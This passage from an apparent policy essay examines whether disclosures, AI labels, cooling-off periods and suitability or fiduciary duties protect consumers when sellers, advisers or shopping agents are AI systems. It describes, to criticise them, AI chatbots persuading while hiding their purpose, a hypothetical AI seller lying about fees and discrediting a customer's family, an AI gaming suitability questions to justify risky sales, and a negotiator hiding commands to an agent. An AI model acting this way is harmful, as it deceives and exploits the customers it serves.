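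The lender's records would not show whether customers had gone to a rival, but the dollar figures worked about as well in the few areas with hardly any competing stores. Only about a fifth of the borrowers invited agreed to take part. According to *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the law blog Credit Slips, the message changed the behaviour only of people whose loans were small relative to their incomes. Those with larger loans may have been unable to stop borrowing, however well they understood the cost.

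### Should lawmakers give up on disclosure?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure mandates fail so regularly that lawmakers should stop relying on them. They doubt that simpler forms would help much, because the decisions themselves are complicated and people already have more notices competing for their attention than they can read. Lawmakers keep adding notices because a notice costs the public budget almost nothing and few people object to it.

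Richard Craswell, another law professor, objects that such attacks use the wrong test. Some disclosures exist to make sellers improve what they offer, so they may succeed even if most customers ignore them. This is the informed-minority argument again, and it depends on enough customers reading the disclosure. Only two in a thousand read software licences, which is too few to make companies improve bad terms.

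The payday experiment is better evidence against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument. Printing a few figures on an envelope cost very little and reduced borrowing for months, although Bertrand and Morse do not claim that better disclosure would solve the problems of payday lending by itself. Overall, the evidence is strongly against long contracts and notices about an adviser's pay, but more favorable to a short statement, shown to the customer when she decides, of what she herself will pay in dollars.

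Even that kind of notice may be less effective when the seller is an AI. The envelope worked in a store where nobody had a reply to it ready. An AI could use what the customer has just said about her next pay date to argue that she will never owe the $270.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Lawmakers have also begun to require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. A California law that took effect in 2019 forbids companies to pass a bot off as human in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act goes further and requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Most of the article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Companies need not give notice where it is obvious from the context that the user is dealing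 with an AI, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*.

The European Commission expects transparency duties to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). They can certainly reduce deception about who is talking. Researchers can test whether they also make people harder to manipulate.

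Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a short argument for a public policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the arguments, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI, some that it was a human expert, and some were told nothing. Participants who saw no label could not tell who had written the message, and 39 percent of them guessed that a human had. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how far the arguments shifted opinions, which was almost ten points out of 100 on average.

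Some earlier experiments found that people respond less favorably to messages they think an AI wrote. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But people may rate a message lower and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after they read a message, which is closer to what a seller cares about.

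In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations just before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with an AI that was given the persuasion prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. The label could hardly have helped, since at least 98 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Almost 30 percent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

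A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its purpose. In this group support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. People argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot say which part of the disclosure weakened the chatbot's influence, and they warn that this effect may fade as people get used to the disclosure.

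Revealing what a chatbot is trying to do has so far worked less well in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were promoted. Among people who used a search engine that placed the promoted books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, barely more than the 20 percent expected by chance. The share was 61.2 percent among people who used a chatbot instructed to promote those books.

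Other participants used the same chatbot after a warning that it would promote certain books, each of which was labelled "Sponsored". They still chose a promoted book 55.5 percent of the time, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. When the chatbot had to hide the promotion, the figure was 40.7 percent. A company would therefore lose few sales by labelling its promotions, and might sell more than it would by hiding them.

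These choices may have been reasonable. The researchers promoted books at random, so a promoted book was on average as good as any other, and a shopper lost nothing by ignoring the warning. People who had faced a persuasive chatbot were also about as willing as the others to keep their book rather than take a dollar. But ignoring such a warning would be expensive for someone choosing a pension product that the seller promotes because its fees are high.

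Perhaps shoppers would react more strongly if they saw the chatbot's sales instructions word for word, as the third British group did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise describe its aims misleadingly. An auditor can easily check a disclosure against the written instructions if they state the aim. But a company could instead train a model to favour its own products, and the instructions would then not show that aim.

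### Software that reads everything

All of these failures involve human readers. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Samuel Becher argue that language models could read contracts and disclosures for people, explain them in plain words and compare them with other offers. This would remove the obstacle that Bakos and colleagues identified, because people would no longer have to read the licences themselves.

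A user's agent could also make a disclosure more useful. A woman with $200,000 in retirement savings may see little difference between yearly fees of 0.2 percent and 1 percent. Her agent could work out that, if the investments grow by 5 percent a year before fees, the more expensive product will leave her with about $73,000 less after 20 years. Like the payday envelope, this shows the cost in dollars, but it is calculated for one person. The agent needs the fees in a standard, machine-readable format to do this reliably, so a disclosure law written for agents would specify data fields rather than type size. Fixed fields would also leave a seller less room to hide commands to the agent in the text, as one negotiator did in the tournament run by Vaccaro and colleagues.

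Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, imagine a user describing in her own words what she does not want companies to do with her data, and an AI agent turning down any contract that allows it. They note that in 2019 the contract-checking tool CLAUDETTE caught 80 percent of unfair clauses after training on only fifty contracts. Language models have improved greatly since then.

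Shoppers with agents of this kind could also form an informed minority large enough to change the terms sellers offer. In the earlier example, once more than a third of shoppers had an agent, the seller would do best to offer the refund clause to everybody. But this works only if the seller cannot tell which shoppers have agents. An online shop may be able to recognise an agent from the way it browses, and could then give fair terms to agents and worse ones to people who shop for themselves. An AI counterparty that writes a separate offer for each customer would make this even easier. People with weak agents could fare almost as badly as people with none.

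Companies could also supply the agents. Pasquale and Carter expect firms that make money from personal data to promote agents with lenient settings, and app stores with similar interests to rank stricter ones lower. They also worry about what happens when agents do what users ask. A bank might offer a small one-time discount to customers who let its app track everything they do in other apps. An agent could reasonably accept this for one user, but if millions accept, the bank learns far more about its customers than it paid for.

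Bartholomew and Becher (2026) point out in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review) that rules on advertising, labels and loan disclosures are all designed for a person weighing a purchase. When an AI agent decides which sellers to show and when to buy, that person may never see the disclosures. A large retailer's agent can favour the retailer's own goods while appearing neutral, and a customer would find this bias harder to detect than a salesman's.

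Bartholomew and Becher's remedy is another disclosure, this time about the agent. A standard label would show which sources the agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. Users would be no more likely to read this label than a software licence, so it matters that Bartholomew and Becher also want independent auditors to verify it. An auditor could give the agent the same shopping task many times, changing only which seller is affiliated with the agent's owner, and check whether its choices change.

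## Do waiting periods and rights to cancel work?

Customers usually read disclosures while the seller is waiting for an answer. Lawmakers have tried to relieve that pressure by giving customers time. A waiting period stops the seller from concluding the deal for some hours or days. A right to cancel lets the deal go through at once but allows the customer to undo it within a set time without giving a reason. Regulators often call both "cooling-off periods", although a customer who does nothing ends up without the deal under a waiting period and bound by it under a right to cancel.

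Suppose 100 people say yes to a salesman. After some thought, 60 of them would still want the product and 40 would not, but half of each group never act. With a right to cancel, 20 people get their money back and another 20 keep something they don't want. With a waiting period, nobody ends up with an unwanted product, but only 30 of the 60 who wanted it come back to buy it. The salesman will try hard to bring back the other 30, because he earns nothing until they return, but he has no such reason to remind buyers that they may cancel.

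In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders give borrowers the details of certain loans secured on their homes three days before the deal. When negotiators from the House and Senate merged their bills, they replaced this waiting period with a right to cancel within three days after signing. The change meant that borrowers had to act to get out of a bad loan. The negotiators gave no reason for it, according to *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern 2014).

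### Hardly anyone cancels

American lawmakers borrowed the right to cancel from Britain, mainly to target door-to-door salesmen. As one witness told the FTC in 1971, a shopper can walk out of a store, but a man who walks out of his own back door still has the salesman in his living room. Since 1974 an FTC rule has given people three days to cancel most purchases they make at home. The rule covers doorstep sales over $25 and also applies to trade shows, according to the legal reference site FindLaw. State laws add similar rights for gym memberships, dance lessons and much else.

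In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that probably had to offer a three-day right to cancel, and nearly nine in ten refused to take part. Those that answered were home-improvement contractors and gyms, because pure doorstep sellers had almost disappeared. Of the 155 businesses that said they gave customers written notice of the right, 35 percent reported that buyers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29 percent reported that fewer than 1 percent of buyers did. Only 3 percent reported cancellation rates of 10 percent or more.

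A 1981 survey for the FTC found much the same among customers. Of more than 1,400 people, many of whom had recently bought something at home, at work or at a sales party, none had used the three-day right to cancel. Most were happy with what they had bought. But about four-fifths had received it only after the three days were over, so they would have had to cancel before seeing it. About a quarter of the few unhappy customers who took no action said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson, which should be less of a concern with a chatbot. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (Hoeppner, 2012) likewise links the weakness of doorstep rights to people's wish to return favours and to stay consistent with their earlier choices.

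Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, people who buy online, by phone or on the doorstep have 14 days to withdraw from the purchase. For goods, the 14 days start on delivery, so the right cannot expire before the buyer receives them. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal button. The right does not cover products whose price moves with financial markets, since a buyer could otherwise hold shares for two weeks and return them if they fell.

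A right to cancel may help consumers even if few of them use it. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may be offering better deals because they fear cancellations. This would be another case of the informed-minority effect, and it has the same weakness, which is that too few customers may act to change how sellers behave. If pressure brings a seller 20 extra sales and one of those customers cancels, the seller still gains 19. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them little or nothing, so the rule is cheap for businesses but does little to deter them.

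Customers may be more likely to use a right to cancel if the seller tells them about it aloud. Among firms that gave only a written notice, 53 percent said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of firms that also mentioned the right aloud. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but at least one seller avoided mentioning the right "because psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

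The default seems to affect what people do even when they know they have a right to cancel. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, describes research at Deakin University in Australia in which customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that lawmakers have kept the right to cancel for reasons other than its effectiveness.

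### Two days to think about car insurance

The best evidence on waiting periods comes from Britain. If a thief steals a car, ordinary motor insurance pays only what the car was worth when it was stolen, which may be thousands of pounds less than the owner paid or still owes the lender. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the difference. Car dealers sold most of it as an add-on when customers signed for the car. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that insurers paid out only about £10 in claims for every £100 that add-on customers paid. It also found that 59 percent of these customers had not thought about GAP insurance before the day they bought it.

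From September 2015, dealers had to give customers written information, including that they could buy the insurance elsewhere, and then wait two clear days before concluding the sale. A customer could complete the sale the day after the dealer introduced the insurance, but only if she contacted the dealer herself. *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018), written by four of the FCA's own economists, measured the effect.

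| | Year before the rule | First year after | Second year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies sold by car dealers | 1,012,000 | 946,000 | 996,000 |
| Policies sold separately | 61,000 | 85,000 | 96,000 |
| Average price at dealers | £375 | £379 | £387 |
| Average price when sold separately | £186 | £176 | £162 |

The drop in dealers' sales looks small, but more people were buying new cars on credit in those years, which should have pushed sales up. Brauner and colleagues therefore needed a product that had benefited from the same boom without falling under the new rule. They chose insurance for tyres and alloy wheels, whose sales had followed a similar trend to GAP sales before 2015. The effect of the rule is then roughly

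effect = change in GAP sales − change in wheel-insurance sales

By this measure, dealers sold 19 percent fewer GAP policies than they would have without the rule, with a margin of error from 16 to 23 percent. They sold 946,000 in the first year, so without the rule they would have sold about 1.17 million (946,000 / 0.81), or some 220,000 more. Separate sellers gained only 24,000 sales, so at most 13 percent of the lost sales moved to them. The FCA had expected about 70 percent of the lost customers to switch to cheaper policies elsewhere.

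Whether this was good for customers depends on why they didn't buy. Brauner and colleagues believe most didn't need the insurance, and some survey answers support them. Among the small group who had meant to buy, remembered a delay and ended up without a policy, about 40 percent said they had changed their minds. The share of dealers' customers who shopped around rose from 17 to 45 percent, and the share who said the salesperson had convinced them fell from 78 to 32 percent. But Brauner and colleagues accept that some of the people who didn't buy may have valued the insurance correctly, like the 30 people in the earlier example who never came back.

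The 19 percent could also be too high, because dealers who could no longer close a GAP sale on the spot may have pushed wheel insurance harder, which would make the comparison misleading. The sales figures also combine the effect of the wait with the effect of the written information that came with it. Of the people who bought from a dealer, 63 percent believed they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer introduced it, so either some dealers broke the rule or many customers forgot the wait.

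Brauner and colleagues estimate that consumers gained £26 million to £28 million a year, a figure that depends partly on an assumption about how many people had been buying insurance they didn't need. Firms spent between £4.8 million and £8.2 million to set up the new process and about £1.4 million a year to run it. Before introducing the rule, the FCA estimated that people who lost a car before their insurance began would have between £90,000 and £490,000 in uninsured losses, a small fraction of the benefit.

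The waiting period did little to improve the insurance itself. Dealers kept more than half of the price both before and after the rule. In February 2024, insurers with 80 percent of the market agreed to stop selling GAP insurance at the request of the FCA, which still thought it poor value, according to Insurance Age's *GAP insurers suspend sales after FCA concerns on fair value*. Insurance Post's *FCA reveals pendulum swing in Gap payouts* reports that claims payments later exceeded premiums, presumably in part because insurers were still paying claims on old policies while selling few new ones.

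The FCA has since applied a shorter wait to some high-risk investments, such as shares sold through crowdfunding sites. Since February 2023, someone investing through a firm for the first time has had to wait 24 hours and then confirm that she wants to go on before the firm can show her an offer she can accept. This cooling-off period, as the FCA calls it, comes before the sale, which suits investments whose prices change. A customer who waits buys at the later price, so she cannot use the delay to profit from price changes at the seller's expense.

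### Australia's four days

Australia adopted a stricter version after a public inquiry found poor value and unfair selling across add-on insurance. Since October 2021, a seller has had to wait four days before selling the insurance, counted from when the customer has both committed to the main purchase and received a standard information sheet. ASIC's *The deferred sales model for add-on insurance* (2021), the financial regulator's guide to the rule, explains that a seller may not take the customer's card details on the first day and process the sale after the fourth, because the customer has to act again for the sale to happen. She cannot waive the wait, even if she insists that she wants the insurance. During the four days, the seller may not pitch it by phone or in person unless she makes contact first, and then only on the subject she raised.

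Australia seems to have no counterpart to the GAP evaluation. Treasury's *Information Request Deferred Sales Model Class Exemptions* asks for evidence on which products the government should exempt, not on whether the four-day wait has helped anyone. Home, travel and comprehensive car insurance are already exempt, because they offer good value or because people could suffer serious losses without them. Treasury's *Exposure draft legislation* (2026) would extend the exemptions until 2031.

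Some sellers avoid the waiting period by denying that their product is insurance. The Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Information Request Deferred Sales Model Class Exemptions* (2026), a submission from a consumer group, describes used-car dealers who do this with extended warranties. Most people who used an online tool to demand refunds for such warranties had bought them on the same day as the car. The tool attracts unhappy customers, so this does not show how common the practice is, but it does show that sellers can remove the wait by relabelling a product. The Insurance Council of Australia's *The Cost of Regulatory Burden* (2025), by contrast, reports industry views that the deferral overlaps with other sales rules, adds friction and makes it harder to suit products to different customers.

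### When the seller never goes home

Delays are based on the idea that customers will think more clearly once the salesman has stopped talking. Rekaiti and Van den Bergh, two economists whom Sovern quotes, say the right to cancel works if, before it runs out, customers' sense of risk returns to normal and they are "no longer exposed to the aggressive sales techniques". A salesman usually leaves the customer alone during the wait because he has other calls to make, but an AI seller may not, since it can send her a new argument every morning at almost no cost and answer each doubt as soon as she has it.

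Even the Australian rule would not stop a chatbot from trying to persuade customers during the four-day wait. It bans most spoken offers in that period but allows written ones, and a chatbot's messages are written. In 2021 written offers were probably brochures or emails, but now a chatbot could send messages tailored to each customer throughout the four days.

A stricter rule would ban contact as well as the sale. Suppose the woman with $200,000 of retirement savings asks to move them into the product that a company's AI system has proposed, and the law imposes a week's wait. During that week the company may not message her, call her or show her advertisements for the product. The system may answer her questions but not add a sales pitch. Afterwards she receives one message, in the regulator's wording, with the yearly fees in dollars and a request to confirm the transfer. If she doesn't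 reply, her money stays where it is.

Waiting a week would cost her very little. If the new product is better, with fees of 0.2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, she loses about $31 by switching a week late. If the new product is the one with the 1 percent fees, switching would cost her $73,000 over 20 years, which is worth roughly $27,000 today at a return of 5 percent. Counting only the cost of the lost week, the rule would be worth having even if it prevented just one bad switch for every 500 good ones it delayed.

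The larger danger is that she never gets round to replying. Abandoning a good switch costs her the same $27,000 as making a bad one. If one in ten people with a good reason to switch failed to come back, the wait would have to prevent at least one bad switch for every ten such people to make up for the loss. The final message matters because it reminds her to reply. A permanent ban on all contact would protect her from the seller, but without a reminder she might not act. If the seller wrote the reminder, its AI would get a second chance to persuade her.

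Silence also doesn't correct what the system said before the week began. If it told her, falsely, that her old plan was about to raise its fees, she will still believe this a week later unless somebody corrects her. The system could also give her reasons to dismiss advice from the people she is likely to ask: "Your daughter will probably tell you to stay put, and here is why she would be wrong." ASIC warns sellers not to use the conversation before the wait to pressure customers into buying after it, but nobody can draw a sharp line between pressure and explanation. A wait helps most if she uses it to consult someone who understands pensions better than she does and has nothing to sell.

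An inspector could check compliance fairly easily by looking in the company's message logs to see whether it contacted her that week. The ban would be harder to apply to general-purpose assistants. If she uses the same assistant for recipes and email, she will not want it to go silent for a week, so the ban would have to cover the subject instead of the whole assistant. The inspector would then have to read what the assistant said. A company might also try to get around the ban by calling the next conversation a "retirement check-up", following the example of the Australian car dealers.

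### Waiting and cancelling when an agent does the buying

If an AI agent buys ten things a day for a user in the EU, and most arrive within days, she can cancel about 140 purchases at any given time. She will not review them all, but her agent could, since it can track every deadline and press a withdrawal button as easily as a purchase button. It might order the same coat from five shops and return four. Sellers can afford a generous right to cancel partly because few people use it. If agents used it routinely, sellers would raise their prices, charge for returns where the law allows or try to keep agents out.

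Lawmakers meant the right to cancel to protect people from sales pressure in their own homes. An AI agent does not feel that pressure, but it may misunderstand what its owner wants. In Anthropic's market, for example, an agent bought a man a snowboard he already owned, a mistake he could spot as soon as he saw the purchase. A right to cancel would still protect users from such mistakes, provided that somebody other than the agent checks what it bought. It helps much less when the agent pays 12 percent too much for a coat that looks fairly priced, because the user would not notice the overpayment either.

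A compulsory wait before every purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and some good offers would expire. A more practical rule would let small, routine purchases go through and hold large or unusual ones until the user approves them. The user would then get fewer requests and might actually read them. The rule would also need to limit total spending, because an agent could otherwise avoid delays by splitting one large order into many small ones.

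Payment systems already have something like a waiting period. European banks must ask for two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, before they make many online payments. They must also tie the approval to a particular amount and recipient. This interrupts the purchase for perhaps ten seconds, which is long enough to catch a wrong amount but not to compare prices or ask a friend. The check mainly shows that the right person is paying. It doesn't settle whether she gets her money back if somebody else made the payment. If a user gives her AI agent a monthly budget in advance, the agent's purchases may go through without even this short pause.

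Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for longer, up to four business days, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That gives a victim time to hear from someone other than the fraudster, which is what a good waiting period should do. But this power would not help the woman moving her savings into an overpriced pension product, because the company selling it has done nothing the bank would recognise as fraud.

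## Do suitability and best-interest duties improve advice?

An adviser can steer a client into an overpriced pension product without lying to her. Fraud law doesn't cover this, and a disclosure or a week's waiting period helps only if she realizes the advice was bad. Lawmakers have therefore imposed duties that apply to the advice itself. In the United States, some of these duties are much stricter than others, and which one applies may depend on the adviser's licence, which few clients think to ask about.

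### From honesty to loyalty

Suppose the woman with $200,000 of retirement savings pays 0.2 percent a year in fees in her former employer's plan. A salesman wants to move the money into a product that charges 1 percent a year and pays him a commission. If his only duty is not to mislead her about the product, he can recommend the move without asking when she plans to retire or telling her that her present plan is cheaper.

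Under a suitability duty, the salesman may recommend only what fits the client's circumstances and aims. He has to know the product, including its risks, costs and penalties, and he has to ask about her age, income, debts and other savings, when she will need the money and how much she could bear to lose. This rules out a speculative fund, as well as a product with heavy charges for early withdrawal if she means to start spending at 62. But if a balanced fund suits her at 0.2 percent, a similar fund will usually pass as suitable at 1 percent, and the salesman may offer the one that pays him.

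Since June 2020, American brokers have had to meet a higher standard when they make recommendations to ordinary customers. *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, has four parts covering disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance. The broker may not put his own interests ahead of the customer's. He must also compare the fund he plans to recommend with other reasonably available choices on cost, return and risk. InvestmentNews' *Brokerages, alts advocates dispute state regulators' Reg BI assessment* (2021) describes this comparison as the main step beyond suitability. For the woman with the $200,000, one of those choices is to leave the money where it is. The broker may still recommend the 1 percent product, and take his commission, if he can give a good reason why it is worth the extra cost to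 her. After the sale, he generally has no duty to monitor her investments.

The SEC never defined "best interest" and said that brokers need not find the single best product. In *Statement on Final Rules Governing Investment Advice*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a dissenting commissioner objected that this left the central standard "far too ambiguous". He also thought the rule was too weak on brokers' pay, since it addressed some sales incentives but not others.

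A fiduciary duty is stricter still. An adviser who owes one must act for the client with loyalty and care for as long as the relationship lasts, so he has to tell her if a cheaper version of her fund appears two years later. He must avoid conflicts of interest or explain them fully enough for her to consent to them. ERISA, the federal law on workplace pensions, goes further and forbids a fiduciary from taking pay that depends on his own advice, such as the salesman's commission, unless he qualifies for an exemption.

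### One conversation about $200,000

That last protection probably doesn't cover her. Under a 1975 regulation, a person who gives investment advice is an ERISA fiduciary only if he meets all five conditions: he recommends investments, does so regularly, has an understanding with the client that he will, expects his advice to be a primary basis for her decisions, and tailors it to her needs. A man who persuades her once to move her savings out of the plan has not advised her regularly.

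The US Department of Labor, which administers ERISA, has tried three times since 2010 to widen the definition of a fiduciary. Its 2024 version would have applied the highest standard to one-time transfers out of workplace plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). Two federal courts in Texas struck down that rule in March 2026, and the department restored its earlier five-part test on 18 March. It also withdrew its view that a first recommendation could count as the start of a regular relationship, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026).

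The US Department of Labor (2026) argued that the 2024 rule had wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents "when there was not a relationship of trust and confidence". It has no current plans for another rule, and Groom Law Group doesn't expect one from this administration. Regulation Best Interest still applies to brokers, and state best-interest standards remain in force, so she still has more protection than a duty of honesty alone. But she may have less protection in the largest financial decision of her life than in the small ones a regular adviser makes for her every quarter.

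### Does a stricter duty change what people buy?

Many advisers give poor advice when little constrains them. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) reports nearly 300 visits by mystery shoppers to financial advisers around Boston. Some shoppers presented a portfolio that chased recent winners, some presented one with too much of their employer's stock, and some presented a well-diversified set of cheap index funds. Advisers encouraged the shoppers who chased recent winners, which served the advisers' own interests. They also urged shoppers with cheap index funds to move into actively managed funds with higher fees, although on any ordinary reading of the evidence those shoppers needed no help.

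Researchers can test whether a legal duty makes a difference by comparing similar advisers across American states, because courts in some states treat brokers as fiduciaries and courts in others do not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) used this difference to study individual sales of deferred annuities, which are insurance contracts that build up savings now and can pay an income later. Where brokers owed a fiduciary duty, buyers' risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher. If the woman's $200,000 grew at 4.25 percent a year instead of 4 percent, she would have about $22,000 more after 20 years.

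The duty also cut affected firms' entry into the market by 16 percent. Whether that is bad depends on why they stayed away. A duty brings fixed costs, such as lawyers and record-keeping, which a firm pays however good its advice is. It also makes bad advice more expensive, because clients can sue over it. If only the fixed costs mattered, a stricter duty would drive out good firms along with bad ones and give the rest little direct reason to improve. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model of the market to separate the two effects and found both. In their simulations, advice kept getting better as the duty became stricter. The simulations depend on the model, so they are less certain than the measured gain, and neither result covers what happened to people who lost access to an adviser altogether.

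The economists Egan, Ge and Tang found a larger shift in variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers paid brokers commissions ranging from nothing to more than 10 percent of the customer's money, and tended to pay more for selling worse products. Sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's financial interests as to the customer's. After the Labor Department proposed an earlier fiduciary rule, which it issued in 2016 and a court struck down two years later, sales of high-cost variable annuities fell by 52 percent. Other things changed in those years too, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between states. Part of the change came from insurers, who made more low-cost products available, so a duty on advisers can help even a client whose own adviser's motives haven't changed.

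Calling someone a fiduciary guarantees little by itself. Boyson (2019) studied American firms that hold both kinds of licence and so can treat one customer as a brokerage client and another as a fiduciary client. Small investors who were fiduciary clients paid higher fees than brokerage clients without getting more financial planning. They also paid more than clients of independent advisers. The duty didn't prevent these higher fees, though it may not have caused them, since customers who choose a fiduciary account may want different things from those who don't.

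### The first years of Regulation Best Interest

The SEC's rule took effect for brokers nationwide on the same day, so there is no group of unaffected states to compare. Most of the early evidence comes from inspections. In 2021 NASAA, the state regulators' association, published a review of 443 firms. According to InvestmentNews' *State regulators* (2021), 65 percent of brokerages did not discuss cheaper or safer products when they recommended complex, costly and risky ones. The share of firms offering such products had risen by 11 percent since the rule took effect. No more than 4 percent of firms had improved any key part of the forms they used to learn about clients, according to FX News Group's *Report shows many US broker-dealers cling to risky products*.

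Brokerages disputed this account. The head of regulatory affairs at Cetera, a large brokerage group, told InvestmentNews that comparing dozens of similar funds and documenting the comparison each time was "a big leap" from suitability. The inspections also covered only the rule's first year or so. But a second round, covering the next two years, found only somewhat better results. Carlton Fields' *NASAA Report on BD Compliance With Reg BI*, a law firm's summary, says the regulators saw steady progress. They also found that firms still relied heavily on their old suitability policies and that efforts to meet the new standard of care "remain perfunctory".

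How advisers were paid still seemed to matter under the new rule. In September 2020, the investment research company Morningstar surveyed advisers by email and received 811 responses (Morningstar, 2021). Advisers who relied on commissions were less likely than those who charged a level fee to put fund costs among their top three priorities. This doesn't prove that commissions changed anyone's priorities, because advisers who care about costs may prefer to charge fees. Neither the survey nor the inspections measured whether customers ended up with better investments. The evidence so far suggests that fiduciary duty has improved what some annuity buyers get, and that Regulation Best Interest has changed firms' paperwork more visibly than their recommendations.

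### Advisers who believe their own advice

All these duties are based on the assumption that bad recommendations come from self-interest or carelessness. Data on Canadian advisers suggest another cause. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined how advisers invested their own money. An earlier draft covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large firms between 1999 and 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*.

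The advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. They traded often, bought investments that had recently done well, chose expensive actively managed funds and held too few kinds of investment. After fees, their own investments trailed the benchmark by about 3 percent a year, much like their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, which suggests they weren't doing it just to get clients to copy them.

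A loyal adviser with these beliefs will sincerely recommend the 1 percent product. The mystery shoppers in Boston could not have distinguished him from a cynical adviser, since both would have talked them out of their index funds. A duty of loyalty doesn't change this adviser's recommendations, but a duty of care might, if a court or regulator is willing to call his beliefs unreasonable. Firms can also change what he sells, whatever he believes, by dropping expensive products or requiring a written reason for recommending one.

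Conflicts of interest can still do harm. A firm that earns more from active funds has reason to hire people who believe in them and to train the rest, so its conflict can lead staff to believe sincerely in those funds. The Canadian evidence means that staff may keep these beliefs for years after the conflict is removed, for example by a ban on commissions.

### Machines with the same habits

AI advice can reflect these beliefs even without commissions. In 2025, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked language models to propose portfolios for private investors. Compared with a broad index fund, the proposed portfolios were more concentrated in particular countries and industries, followed recent trends more closely, relied more on active funds, and cost more. The Canadian advisers made largely the same mistakes, and the models presumably learned them from what people write about investing. Instructions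 meant to correct the bias removed only part of it.

Other tests gave mixed results. Oehler and Horn (2024) found that ChatGPT's suggestions for investing a lump sum compared well with those of robo-advisers, automated services that choose a portfolio from a questionnaire. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? put 40 everyday questions to six AI tools. One was how to invest a yearly allowance of £25,000 in a tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both answered as if the £25,000 figure were right.

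Developers have replaced all the models in these tests with much more capable ones, so the error rates are out of date. The investing habits may last longer, because a better model can still learn them from the same kind of writing. If millions of people ask the same model, they may also all get the same mistaken advice, whereas human advisers differ in what they recommend. In a 2016 draft of their paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that differences in advisers' beliefs caused substantial variation in the quality and cost of advice, so some clients were lucky in their adviser.

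### Can a chatbot know its client?

How well a suitability duty works depends on what the adviser finds out about the client. A chatbot can ask 50 questions, explain each one and notice when a client who says she can bear losses also says she needs the money in two years. Human advisers often work from a form. But a general-purpose assistant may answer without asking any questions, as the Which? example shows, and a short chat can leave large gaps. In Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, agents often misjudged what their owners liked after a short chat, and misjudging a client's tolerance for losses does more harm than misjudging her taste in books.

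Software could make it hard to skip the first step of the duty, which is to learn the client's circumstances. A company can program its AI adviser to recommend nothing until the client has given her age, her debts and the date she will need the money. A supervisor can't enforce that rule as strictly on a thousand human brokers.

The matching step is easier to corrupt. A broker who wants to sell a risky fund can nudge the client into calling herself adventurous, then file her answer as proof that the fund suits her. An AI system rewarded for selling risky funds could learn to do this better than a broker, by choosing for each client the wording most likely to produce the answer that justifies the sale, and the file would show nothing wrong. For example, "Could you accept some ups and downs in return for growth?" and "Could you manage if you lost $60,000?" may describe the same investment.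 The details that help an adviser give suitable advice, such as a recent bereavement or a fear of running out of money, also make a sales pitch more effective, so a duty to know the client needs limits on what else the company may do with the answers.

These duties suit AI better than disclosure does in one respect, because they don't depend on the client's understanding. Even if she misreads every fee, the adviser must still recommend something that suits her. But the duties don't protect her from an AI that openly sells its owner's products without recommending any of them as right for her. Companies therefore have a strong reason to describe an adviser as something else.

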